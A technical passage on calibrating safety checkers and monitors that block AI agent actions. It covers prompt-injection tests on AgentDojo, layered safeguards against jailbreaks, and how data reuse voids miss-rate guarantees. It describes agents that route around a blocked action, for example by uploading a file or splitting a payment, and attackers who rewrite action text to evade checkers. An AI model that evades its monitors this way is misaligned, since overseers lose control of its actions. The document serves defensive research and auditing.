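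The test was also hard because it left out context. A request to send a message may be unsafe only because it came from an attacker, and the instruction alone does not show where it came from. In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored both calls equally in the other 108.

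### Testing the gate on a live agent

Ray also ran an agent with and without a gate on 949 AgentDojo episodes, each with a planted instruction. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The gates used fixed thresholds instead of calibrated ones, so the results show how blocking affects an agent but do not test the guarantee.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
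|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 3B checker, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |
| 7B checker, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |

The 3B checker's gate greatly reduced successful attacks, but partly by blocking a large share of all calls. On tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where most of the attacks succeeded, it blocked 60% of calls and cut successful attacks from 25 to 3 (88%). If the agent never retried, blocking calls at random at that rate would stop 60% of attacks that need one call and 84% of those that need two. On office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the checker's gate blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26% to 16%.

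A static test also poorly predicts how a gate will perform. Ray ran Gemma-2-9B, the reference model in the comparison of 23 checkers, as a gate at three high thresholds on two groups of tasks. None of the thresholds clearly reduced attacks. The strictest blocked 35% of calls on banking tasks, and attacks fell only from 12 to 9 of 144.

### How blocking changes later proposals

Ray then repeated the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, 389 episodes in all, and compared results episode by episode. With the 3B checker, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With the 7B checker, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that the gates caused some attacks to succeed by steering the agent onto a different path.

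That is plausible, but random variation may explain some of these cases. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 of these 389 episodes in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to blocking. Repeating each condition several times would separate the effect of blocking from random variation.

However, blocking can almost certainly change what an agent does next. An agent that fails to send a file by email may upload it to a shared folder instead, or split a blocked payment into smaller ones. These second attempts do not occur in episodes recorded without a gate. They may also score lower than the original proposals, because the agent makes them only after the checker has flagged the obvious version. The unsafe actions the gate checks in use are then no longer exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and neither method's guarantee holds.

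More data from ungated episodes cannot solve this. Ray proves it with two imaginary agents, A and B, that each take two actions. The first action is unsafe half the time, and the checker gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, the second is safe for both agents, so their ungated records look identical. If the gate blocks the first action, A's second action is safe, but B's is unsafe half the time. Preventing all harm therefore requires blocking one action for A and two for B, which stops an average of 0.5 safe actions per episode for A and 1.0 for B. The operator cannot tell from ungated records which agent it has.

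When blocking an action affects what the agent does next, a single fixed threshold may also be a poor rule. Ray calculated the best gates for a small model of an agent that retries once after a block, with a 5% limit on unsafe episodes. The agent's second proposal always has the same score, but it is much more likely to be unsafe if the blocked one scored high. The best gate that uses the earlier score blocks an average of 0.55 safe actions per episode, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that only applies a threshold drawn at random at the start of each episode and then held fixed.

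One way to restore the guarantee is to end the episode at the first flagged action and hand the task to a person. Until then, the episode runs as it would without a gate, so ungated episodes are valid calibration data. Stopping early can only remove later misses. However, any false alarm also ends the episode. With a 2% false-alarm rate per action and independent errors, the gate would interrupt 64% of harmless tasks with 50 actions.

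If the agent has to continue after a block, the operator can fix a threshold, run the agent with the gate in place and count unsafe episodes. The operator needs at least 59 independent episodes, all without an unsafe action, to be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe episodes is at most 5%. Conformal risk control is not suitable for choosing between thresholds here, because it assumes that a stricter gate never increases the loss, and a stricter gate might provoke a retry that gets through. Learn then Test still works if the operator runs fresh episodes at each candidate threshold and corrects for the number tested.

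### Adversarial rewriting

Attackers can also lower an action's score by changing the text that the checker reads, without changing what the action does. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that they can cause this way at any threshold. With the first calibration method, Ray shows that

P(unsafe episode) ≤ R + Hη,

up to a maximum of 1, provided that unsafe actions were exchangeable before the rewriting. The extra term grows with the length of the episode because the attacker can interfere at every step.

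If the operator knows η, they can restore the original bound by calibrating to R/H − η. In the example with 50 actions, R/H is 0.1%, so this works only if rewriting raises the miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Ray found that, at a fixed threshold, rewriting raised the miss rates of eight of 11 checkers by 20 to 60 percentage points. With 50 actions, even the smallest of these increases would make the bound useless. Such tests also cannot establish η, because an attacker may find a more effective change than the testers did.

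### Several checkers on one action

Many systems use several checkers and block an action if any of them flags it. An unsafe action then gets through only if every checker misses it. If three checkers each miss 5% of unsafe actions independently, only 0.0125% of unsafe actions, or one in 8,000, get past all three.

The three checkers' 5% miss rates can be multiplied to give 0.0125% only if their misses are independent. Multiplying would save data because, for 95% confidence, certifying a 5% miss rate takes 59 unsafe cases, whereas certifying 0.0125% directly takes about 24,000. Without independence, the combination is guaranteed only to miss no more unsafe actions than the best checker alone. Ray gives the corresponding limits for false alarms. If each checker flags 2% of safe actions, the combination flags between 2% and 6%. Extra checkers can therefore add false alarms without catching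 any more unsafe actions.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for layered AI safeguards, models what happens when checkers share a weakness. With probability γ, a common cause such as the same training data may make all of them fail together. Otherwise they fail independently, with miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The chance that all of them miss is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

If γ is 1%, three checkers with 5% miss rates have a combined bound of 1.01%, about 80 times the bound for independent checkers. Adding more checkers cannot bring the bound below 1%. Within this model, that requires reducing the common cause, for instance by training the checkers on different data.

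Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether seven safeguards around a language model failed on different harmful requests. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 requests, adapting the attack to each one. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. One safeguard stopped almost everything. Among the other six, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65.

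Much of that correlation came from the requests. Two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model already had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded without protection removed 71% of the average correlation. The prompts differed between safeguards, so these figures do not measure the chance that two checkers miss the same action. But they are evidence that two checkers may fail together even if they work differently, because some requests are harder to stop.

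The seven layers also provided much less protection than one would expect from seven. One guard model reduced successful attacks from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. Under a second kind of attack, 19% got past the guard model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack, more attacks succeeded than predicted from separate measurements, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate measurements.

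A safer approach is to calibrate the combination as one checker. An operator can use other data to fix a common scale for the checkers' scores, then take each action's highest score and apply the rank rule to it. The guarantee then holds however the checkers' errors are related, and calibration needs no more unsafe examples than it would for one checker at the same target. This method cannot certify a miss rate of one in 8,000 from a few hundred examples, but multiplying the checkers' separate miss rates cannot do so reliably either.

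### Chains of separately calibrated stages

Some agents pass each case through several stages that different suppliers have trained and calibrated. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies how to bound the risk of such a chain without recalibrating it. In the test system, one stage classified network traffic and another identified the type of attack. Each stage produced a set of possible labels and failed if the correct one was missing. The chain failed if either stage did, so

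P(chain fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q,

where p₁ and p₂ are the stages' failure rates and q is the chance that both fail on the same case.

If the suppliers calibrate each stage to an average failure rate of 5%, the chain's average failure rate is at most 10%. A particular installed chain may do worse, so Li audits it on fresh labelled cases. The certified bound is the sum of upper confidence limits for p₁ and p₂, minus a lower confidence limit for q.

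With more than two stages, Li links the stages in a tree and subtracts only the overlaps between linked stages from the sum of the failure rates. This is valid because each stage after the first adds at most the failures it does not share with the stage it is linked to. For example, if three stages always fail together, on 3% of cases, their failure rates add up to 9%. The tree has two links, so the bound is 9% − 6% = 3%, which is the true risk. Subtracting the overlaps of all three pairs would wrongly give zero.

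Li tested the certificate on 12 combinations of language model and dataset, with audits of 1,376 or 3,500 cases. On average, the limits for the two stages added up to 10.6%, and subtracting the overlap lowered this to 9.9%. Counting failures of the whole chain directly gave a limit of 8.6%. Li compares the last two figures with the suppliers' 10% and reports relative improvements of 0.6% and 13.7%. The comparison is uneven because the 10% is a bound on the average, while the other figures are confidence limits for installed chains. Compared with the 10.6%, subtracting the overlap lowers the limit by 0.7 percentage points and counting directly lowers it by 2.0.

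The direct count will usually be better for two stages. Measuring the overlap requires both stages' results on the same cases, and anyone with those results can also count how often the chain failed. The certificate is more useful when the operator has only summaries for each stage and pair. Both methods need a large audit. With 109 or 397 cases, the direct count gave an average limit of 12.4%, which is worse than the suppliers' figure.

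Compared with independent failures, correlated failures make a chain in which every stage has to succeed less likely to fail, but they make it more likely that a checker will miss the same cases as the component it is supposed to back up. Suppose two components each fail on 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3, close to the average that Li measured. At least one fails on 8.3% of cases, compared with 9.8% if they were independent, and both fail on 1.7%, compared with 0.25%.

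Using a different language model for each stage did not make the failures more independent. On the dataset where failures were clearly correlated, the correlation was 0.51 whether the two stages used the same model or different ones. As with the layered safeguards, the likely cause is that some cases are hard for every model. An operator who buys a second checker from another supplier should therefore measure how often both checkers miss the same unsafe action before relying on them to fail independently.

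The certificate covers only cases like those in the audit. When Li calibrated the first stage on one dataset and ran it on the other, it failed on every case in all 12 tests, even where its top label was right 78% of the time. In at least 96% of cases the stage returned no label. An operator would notice this and could send those cases to a person. A checker with a single threshold gives no such warning, because an unsafe action that scores below the threshold looks the same as a safe one.

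## How tuning and data reuse void the bound

The proofs behind these bounds assume that the developers fixed the score function, the target α, and the rule that turns scores into a threshold before looking at the calibration labels. If the labels influenced any of these, the developers have to correct for it, as Learn then Test does when it chooses among many settings. Otherwise the rank argument fails at its first step, which assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are interchangeable. They aren't, because only the calibration cases helped to shape the checker.

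The simplest way to void the bound is to pick the threshold by its error on the sample. In Tong and colleagues' simulation, about half of the thresholds chosen this way had error rates above their target. Other violations are harder to notice because developers still apply the correct rule at the end.

### Choosing the best of twenty scorers

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts that each turn a language model into a checker. The team scores the same 99 unsafe cases with every prompt and applies the rank rule with a 1% target, so each prompt's threshold is the lowest of its 99 scores. It then deploys the prompt with the highest threshold, because that prompt raises the fewest false alarms.

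Assume that all 20 prompts are equally good, with the same score distributions, and that their calibration scores are independent. A prompt fixed in advance would have an average miss rate of 1/100. The prompt with the highest threshold has the highest true miss rate of the 20, which on average is

E[highest miss rate] ≈ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) / 99 ≈ 3.6%.

The sum in brackets is the 20th harmonic number, about 3.60. It appears because each miss rate is approximately exponentially distributed with mean 1/99, and the largest of 20 such rates averages 3.60 times that mean. An exact formula in *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) gives 3.56% for this average. The deployed threshold is almost certain to miss more than 1% of unsafe cases, whereas a threshold for a prompt fixed in advance would do so 37% of the time.

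The rank argument still holds for each prompt on its own. But the team picked the chosen prompt for its lack of low calibration scores, so a new unsafe case is more likely to rank lowest under it.

Correlated scorers raise the miss rate less, because their thresholds rise and fall together and the team gains little by picking the highest. If the 20 prompts were four independent prompts with five copies of each, the average miss rate would be 2.1%. If all 20 ranked every case identically, it would stay at 1%. Real prompts for one model probably fall somewhere in between. The union bound limits the average to just under 4% for any 20 scorers, however the team chooses among them, if the cases are independent.

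Larger calibration sets also reduce the harm. With 9,999 unsafe cases and 20 independent scorers, the average miss rate would be about 1.2%.

### Changing the target after seeing false alarms

An operator with 99 unsafe cases tries targets of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and stops at the first one that gives few enough false alarms. The rank rule needs a rank fixed in advance, but here the rank depends on the calibration scores.

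Suppose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold with a true miss rate of 5%. In about 12% of calibration sets, at most two unsafe cases score below that threshold. The operator then stops at a target of 3% or less and deploys a threshold that misses about 6% of unsafe cases on average. In other calibration sets the stated target is too high, but a user who reads "3%" cannot tell which kind of set the operator drew.

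### Redrawing the split until it looks good

Drawing 20 calibration sets for one checker and keeping the highest threshold has the same effect as choosing among 20 independent scorers. Papamichalis and colleagues tested this on prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. Choosing the worst of 20 draws lowered average coverage from 90.0% to 89.2%. The drop was small because their calibration sets were much larger than 99 cases. An honest calibration could also have produced the chosen threshold, so the threshold alone can't prove that someone selected it.

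When every split comes from one pool, the effect of picking a split that "looks good" depends on the operator's criterion. Picking the one with the fewest false alarms tends to select a high threshold, which causes more misses. If the operator instead looks for the fewest misses on the test half, the chosen split tends to have the lowest-scoring unsafe cases in the calibration half. That lowers the threshold and makes the checker stricter, but the miss rate reported on the test half is then too low.

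### Retraining on the misses

Suppose a team calibrates on 1,000 unsafe cases with a 5% target, which allows 49 misses. The team then adds the 49 missed cases to the training data, retrains the checker and recalibrates on the same 1,000 cases. In the worst case, the new checker memorises those 49 cases and scores all others as before. The rule then allows another 49 misses, so the threshold moves up to the 99th-lowest of the original scores. The average miss rate on new cases rises to 9.9%, although the calibration report still shows 49 misses out of 1,000.

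The damage is smaller when cases leak into training for reasons unrelated to their scores. If u of the n calibration cases have leaked and the checker catches them all, the whole allowance for misses goes to the other n − u. The bound on the average miss rate then rises from α to

α(n + 1) / (n − u + 1).

*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) proves this for a method that marks which parts of an artificially sharpened image to trust. With 1,000 cases and a 5% target, 200 leaked cases raise the bound to 6.2% and 500 raise it to 10%.

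*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for ranks and shows that a checker can reach this limit by memorising the reused cases. If every calibration case was used to fit the score, the only threshold valid for every possible score is one that blocks everything.

Outsiders often can't count the leaked cases. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in text an agent reads. For only two of the detectors was there enough information about the training data to search it for benchmark items.

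### Near-duplicates and reference lists

Training on a close copy of a calibration case can raise the bound as much as training on the case itself. If the checker has memorised copies of 15% of the calibration attacks, a 5% bound becomes about 5.9% under the formula for leaked cases.

Searching for exact matches can miss reused data. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checked prompt collections for overlap with its training pool, both by shared runs of 13 tokens (words or word fragments) and by similarity of meaning. AdvBench, a collection of attacks, had little overlap by the first measure, but about 15% of its prompts were close paraphrases of text in the pool. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found that duplicates in a benchmark for detecting passwords and keys in code raised a standard accuracy measure by up to 26%.

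The remedy in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) is to group each original with all its copies and variants before splitting the data. This prevents leakage but does not make the cases independent. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of passport-style photographs, put each person's images in only one split. Each calibration set still drew its 760 to 1,020 images from just 55 people, and one person could supply up to 14% of them. The paper therefore assumes that the images are exchangeable and does not claim that separating the people proves it.

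Some checkers score a case by comparing it with a reference list, as Hasan does with known toxins. A calibration case on the list matches itself and scores higher than a new hazard would, so the threshold ends up too high. If only test cases are on the list, the threshold is sound but the measured miss rate is too low. If both calibration and test cases are on the list, the test appears to confirm the bound, and the error shows up only when the checker is in use.

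The same problem arises when a language model's prompt includes worked examples. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) draws those examples from a separate pool before it forms the calibration and test sets.

### Removing suspicious calibration cases

Developers may also delete calibration cases that look mislabelled. Suppose they remove the 20 lowest-scoring of 1,000 unsafe cases, but all 20 were labelled correctly. The rule then picks the 49th-lowest of the remaining scores, which was originally the 69th-lowest, and the average miss rate is 6.9% instead of 5%.

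*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) shows that the guarantee after such trimming applies to cases like those that remain. Trimming helps if the filter removes a much larger share of mislabeled cases than of correctly labeled ones, and if its choice of which correctly labeled cases to keep is unrelated to their suspicion scores. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong and a filter keeps 95% of the correctly labeled cases and 30% of the mislabeled ones, the share of wrong labels falls to 3.4%. A filter that removes both at the same rate leaves that share unchanged. The developers must also set the filter's cut-off without using the calibration set, or correct for the choice.

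### Error counts from the calibration set

With 100 unsafe calibration cases, a 5% target and no ties, exactly four of the cases score below the threshold, whether the checker is good or bad. Reporting "4% missed in calibration" therefore adds no evidence. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, makes the general point that binomial confidence intervals do not apply to error counts from the sample that set the threshold, because those cases are not independent trials of a fixed rule.

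Zwart's remedy is to freeze the threshold and count errors on a separate audit set, where exact binomial limits are valid. These limits hold for a quantity and a threshold chosen before the audit, but not for the threshold that looks best after a series of audits.

For the checkers described here, measuring false alarms may need no extra data. The threshold depends only on unsafe cases, so an independent set of safe cases can give a valid false-alarm count, provided nobody used those safe cases to choose the checker or the target.

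### When repeated selection stays valid

Some systems set several thresholds in sequence and calibrate each one only on the cases that passed the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues studied this for supply-chain stock levels, where each level must cover demand in the situations that the previous levels handled. They found two ways that repeated selection can be valid.

The first uses the same calibration cases at every stage, with all scores fixed in advance. The operator must drop the case that set each threshold before moving to the next stage. In their example with 40 cases, a new case should pass both stages at least 25% of the time. Keeping the case that set the first threshold lowers this to 10/41, or 24.4%. That case passes the first stage because its own score set the threshold, which is never true of a new case.

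The second way uses fresh cases at every stage, so developers can refit later scores using earlier results. In a simulated three-stage supply chain, fresh cases gave a final success rate of 82.0% against a required 81.8%. Reusing all 1,200 cases at every stage while refitting the scores also gave 82.0%, but no proof supports this procedure, so the result doesn't show that reuse is safe in general.

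Fresh cases can run out quickly. When Yang and colleagues divided 300 cases among ten stages, about two-thirds of runs had at least one stage with too few cases for a usable threshold. A compromise is to refit only occasionally and use fresh cases after each refit.

### Repairs for choosing among scorers

The usual fix is to split the data into three sets, one for training, one for choosing the scorer and one for setting the threshold. Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* that this keeps the average guarantee no matter how many scorers the developers compare. The calibration set has to stay untouched until they have chosen a scorer.

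They tested the method on difficult photographs, with 1,000 images for tuning, 2,000 for calibration and an 80% coverage target. Over 50 random splits, the threshold found during tuning gave 79.1% coverage, while recalibrating on the untouched images gave 80.1%. Recalibration also raised the average number of labels per image from 23.8 to 25.3. On a small dataset of diabetes patients, both approaches gave 80.5% coverage, so the lack of a guarantee had no visible effect.

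Giving more of the data to tuning leaves less for calibration. When Wu and colleagues raised the tuning share from 20% to 80%, average coverage barely changed, but the 95th-percentile label set size varied about twice as much between splits. They recommend enlarging the tuning set only until the choice of scorer stabilizes.

A union bound lets developers choose and calibrate on the same cases. For the average guarantee, the simplest version gives each of the 20 scorers a target of 1%/20 = 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 unsafe cases. If the cases are independent and every threshold is the lowest score, a direct bound on the highest of the 20 miss rates requires only 398. For a 1% target, the minimum numbers of unsafe calibration cases are:

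| Method | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer, fixed in advance | 99 | 299 |
| Choose among 20 on a separate set | 99, plus the tuning set | 299, plus the tuning set |
| Choose among 20 on the calibration set | 398 | 597 |

Another repair is to include the new case when choosing the scorer. The system adds the new case to the unsafe calibration cases, chooses a scorer using the whole collection, and then ranks the new case's score. The choice has to treat every case in the collection alike. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) uses this method to keep the average guarantee. This approach needs no extra labels, but the system has to repeat the selection for every new case.

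### Methods that allow a data-chosen target

An operator who wants to choose α after seeing the results can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, since its bound holds for every threshold at once. With 1,000 independent unsafe cases and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the true miss rate is the sample miss rate plus 4.3 percentage points.

E-values offer a different guarantee. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the new case is unsafe. A simple one takes a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the suspicion score, and divides the new case's strangeness by the average over the calibration cases and the new case together. The checker passes the case if its e-value is at least 1/α. A miss at a data-chosen target, α̂, therefore means that 1/α̂ is no larger than the e-value. Averaging over all cases, with 1/α̂ counted for a miss and 0 otherwise, gives

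E[(1 if missed, otherwise 0) / α̂] ≤ 1.

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a limit on the average ratio of the actual error probability to the stated one. The miss rate can still exceed 3% when the operator states 3%.

E-values can also make a checker much stricter. If unsafe cases have an average suspicion score of 0.9, their average strangeness is 0.1, and no new case can have an e-value much above 10. A 5% target requires an e-value of at least 20, so the checker would flag everything, even if its scores separated safe and unsafe cases perfectly. A different strangeness scale might work better, but the operator has to choose it beforehand.

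### Recalibrating after a model update

Updating the checker changes its scores, so the old threshold loses its guarantee. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated model, collecting and scoring new calibration cases, setting the threshold and only then deploying it. In principle, the developers could rescore the old cases instead if the update didn't depend on them in any way, but that is hard to ensure when poor calibration results prompted the update.

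Frequent updates require a lot of fresh data. A company that updates its checker weekly needs at least 59 new unsafe cases each time, or 3,068 a year, to be 95% confident that a given threshold misses no more than 5% of unsafe cases. To be 95% confident that all 52 of the year's thresholds meet that target, it needs 136 each time, or 7,072 a year.

Updating the system that a checker monitors can matter as much. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that updating an agent shifts the scores of its answers, and recommends recalibrating on output from the new version.

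Recalibration restores the overall error rate, but individual decisions can still change. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) studied image classifiers whose list of possible labels grows over time. After recalibration, at least one decision about an old label had changed on 53% to 90% of new images, depending on the setting. This happened because the score compared each label with an average over all labels, so adding a label changed every score. Scoring and calibrating each label separately avoids this, though it can affect how many labels the system returns.

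### Can an auditor reproduce the threshold?

An auditor who repeats an honest calibration on new data will almost certainly get a different threshold. Papamichalis and colleagues prove that two independent calibrations with continuous scores have zero probability of agreeing exactly. In their test on ImageNet photographs, two calibrations gave the same set of labels for only 65% of images.

The disagreement is usually smaller for a checker that only flags or passes, because two thresholds give different results only on cases that score between them. If each threshold is calibrated on 1,000 unsafe cases with a 5% target, the two disagree on about 0.8% of unsafe cases on average. A different threshold is therefore not evidence of cheating. The auditor learns more by testing the deployed threshold on fresh unsafe cases.

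When two parties need an identical threshold, Papamichalis and colleagues propose that both round to a shared grid of values. The parties must set the grid's position at random before drawing any data. They always round in the stricter direction, so the average guarantee still holds.

With 25,000 simulated cases, the thresholds matched in 95% of pairs. Coverage rose from 90.0% to 91.3%, and the average number of labels rose from 15 to 18. With a stricter setting, all 100 pairs matched, but the average rose to 56 labels. The increase is also large for small calibration sets. With 800 images of handwritten digits, the average number of labels more than tripled under a setting that allowed 10% of pairs to differ.

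Rounding also makes redrawing less useful, since most draws give the same threshold. If two calibrations give different thresholds at most 1% of the time, 20 draws produce more than one threshold at most 19% of the time. In the experiment, they did so in 1.3% of trials.

### What a stated bound should disclose

A reader can judge a stated miss-rate bound only if the developers disclose:

- the rate they bounded, the target α, and whether the bound holds on average or with a stated confidence;
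- the number of unsafe calibration cases, where and when they collected them, and how many independent sources they came from, such as people, templates or families;
- how many scorers, prompts, targets and splits they tried, on which data, and how they corrected for the choice;
- how they checked for calibration cases, or close copies of them, in training data and reference lists, and which cases they removed or relabelled;
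- the exact version of the checker they calibrated, and any later changes to it or to the system it monitors;
- the false-alarm rate, and the number of misses and cases in a separate audit.
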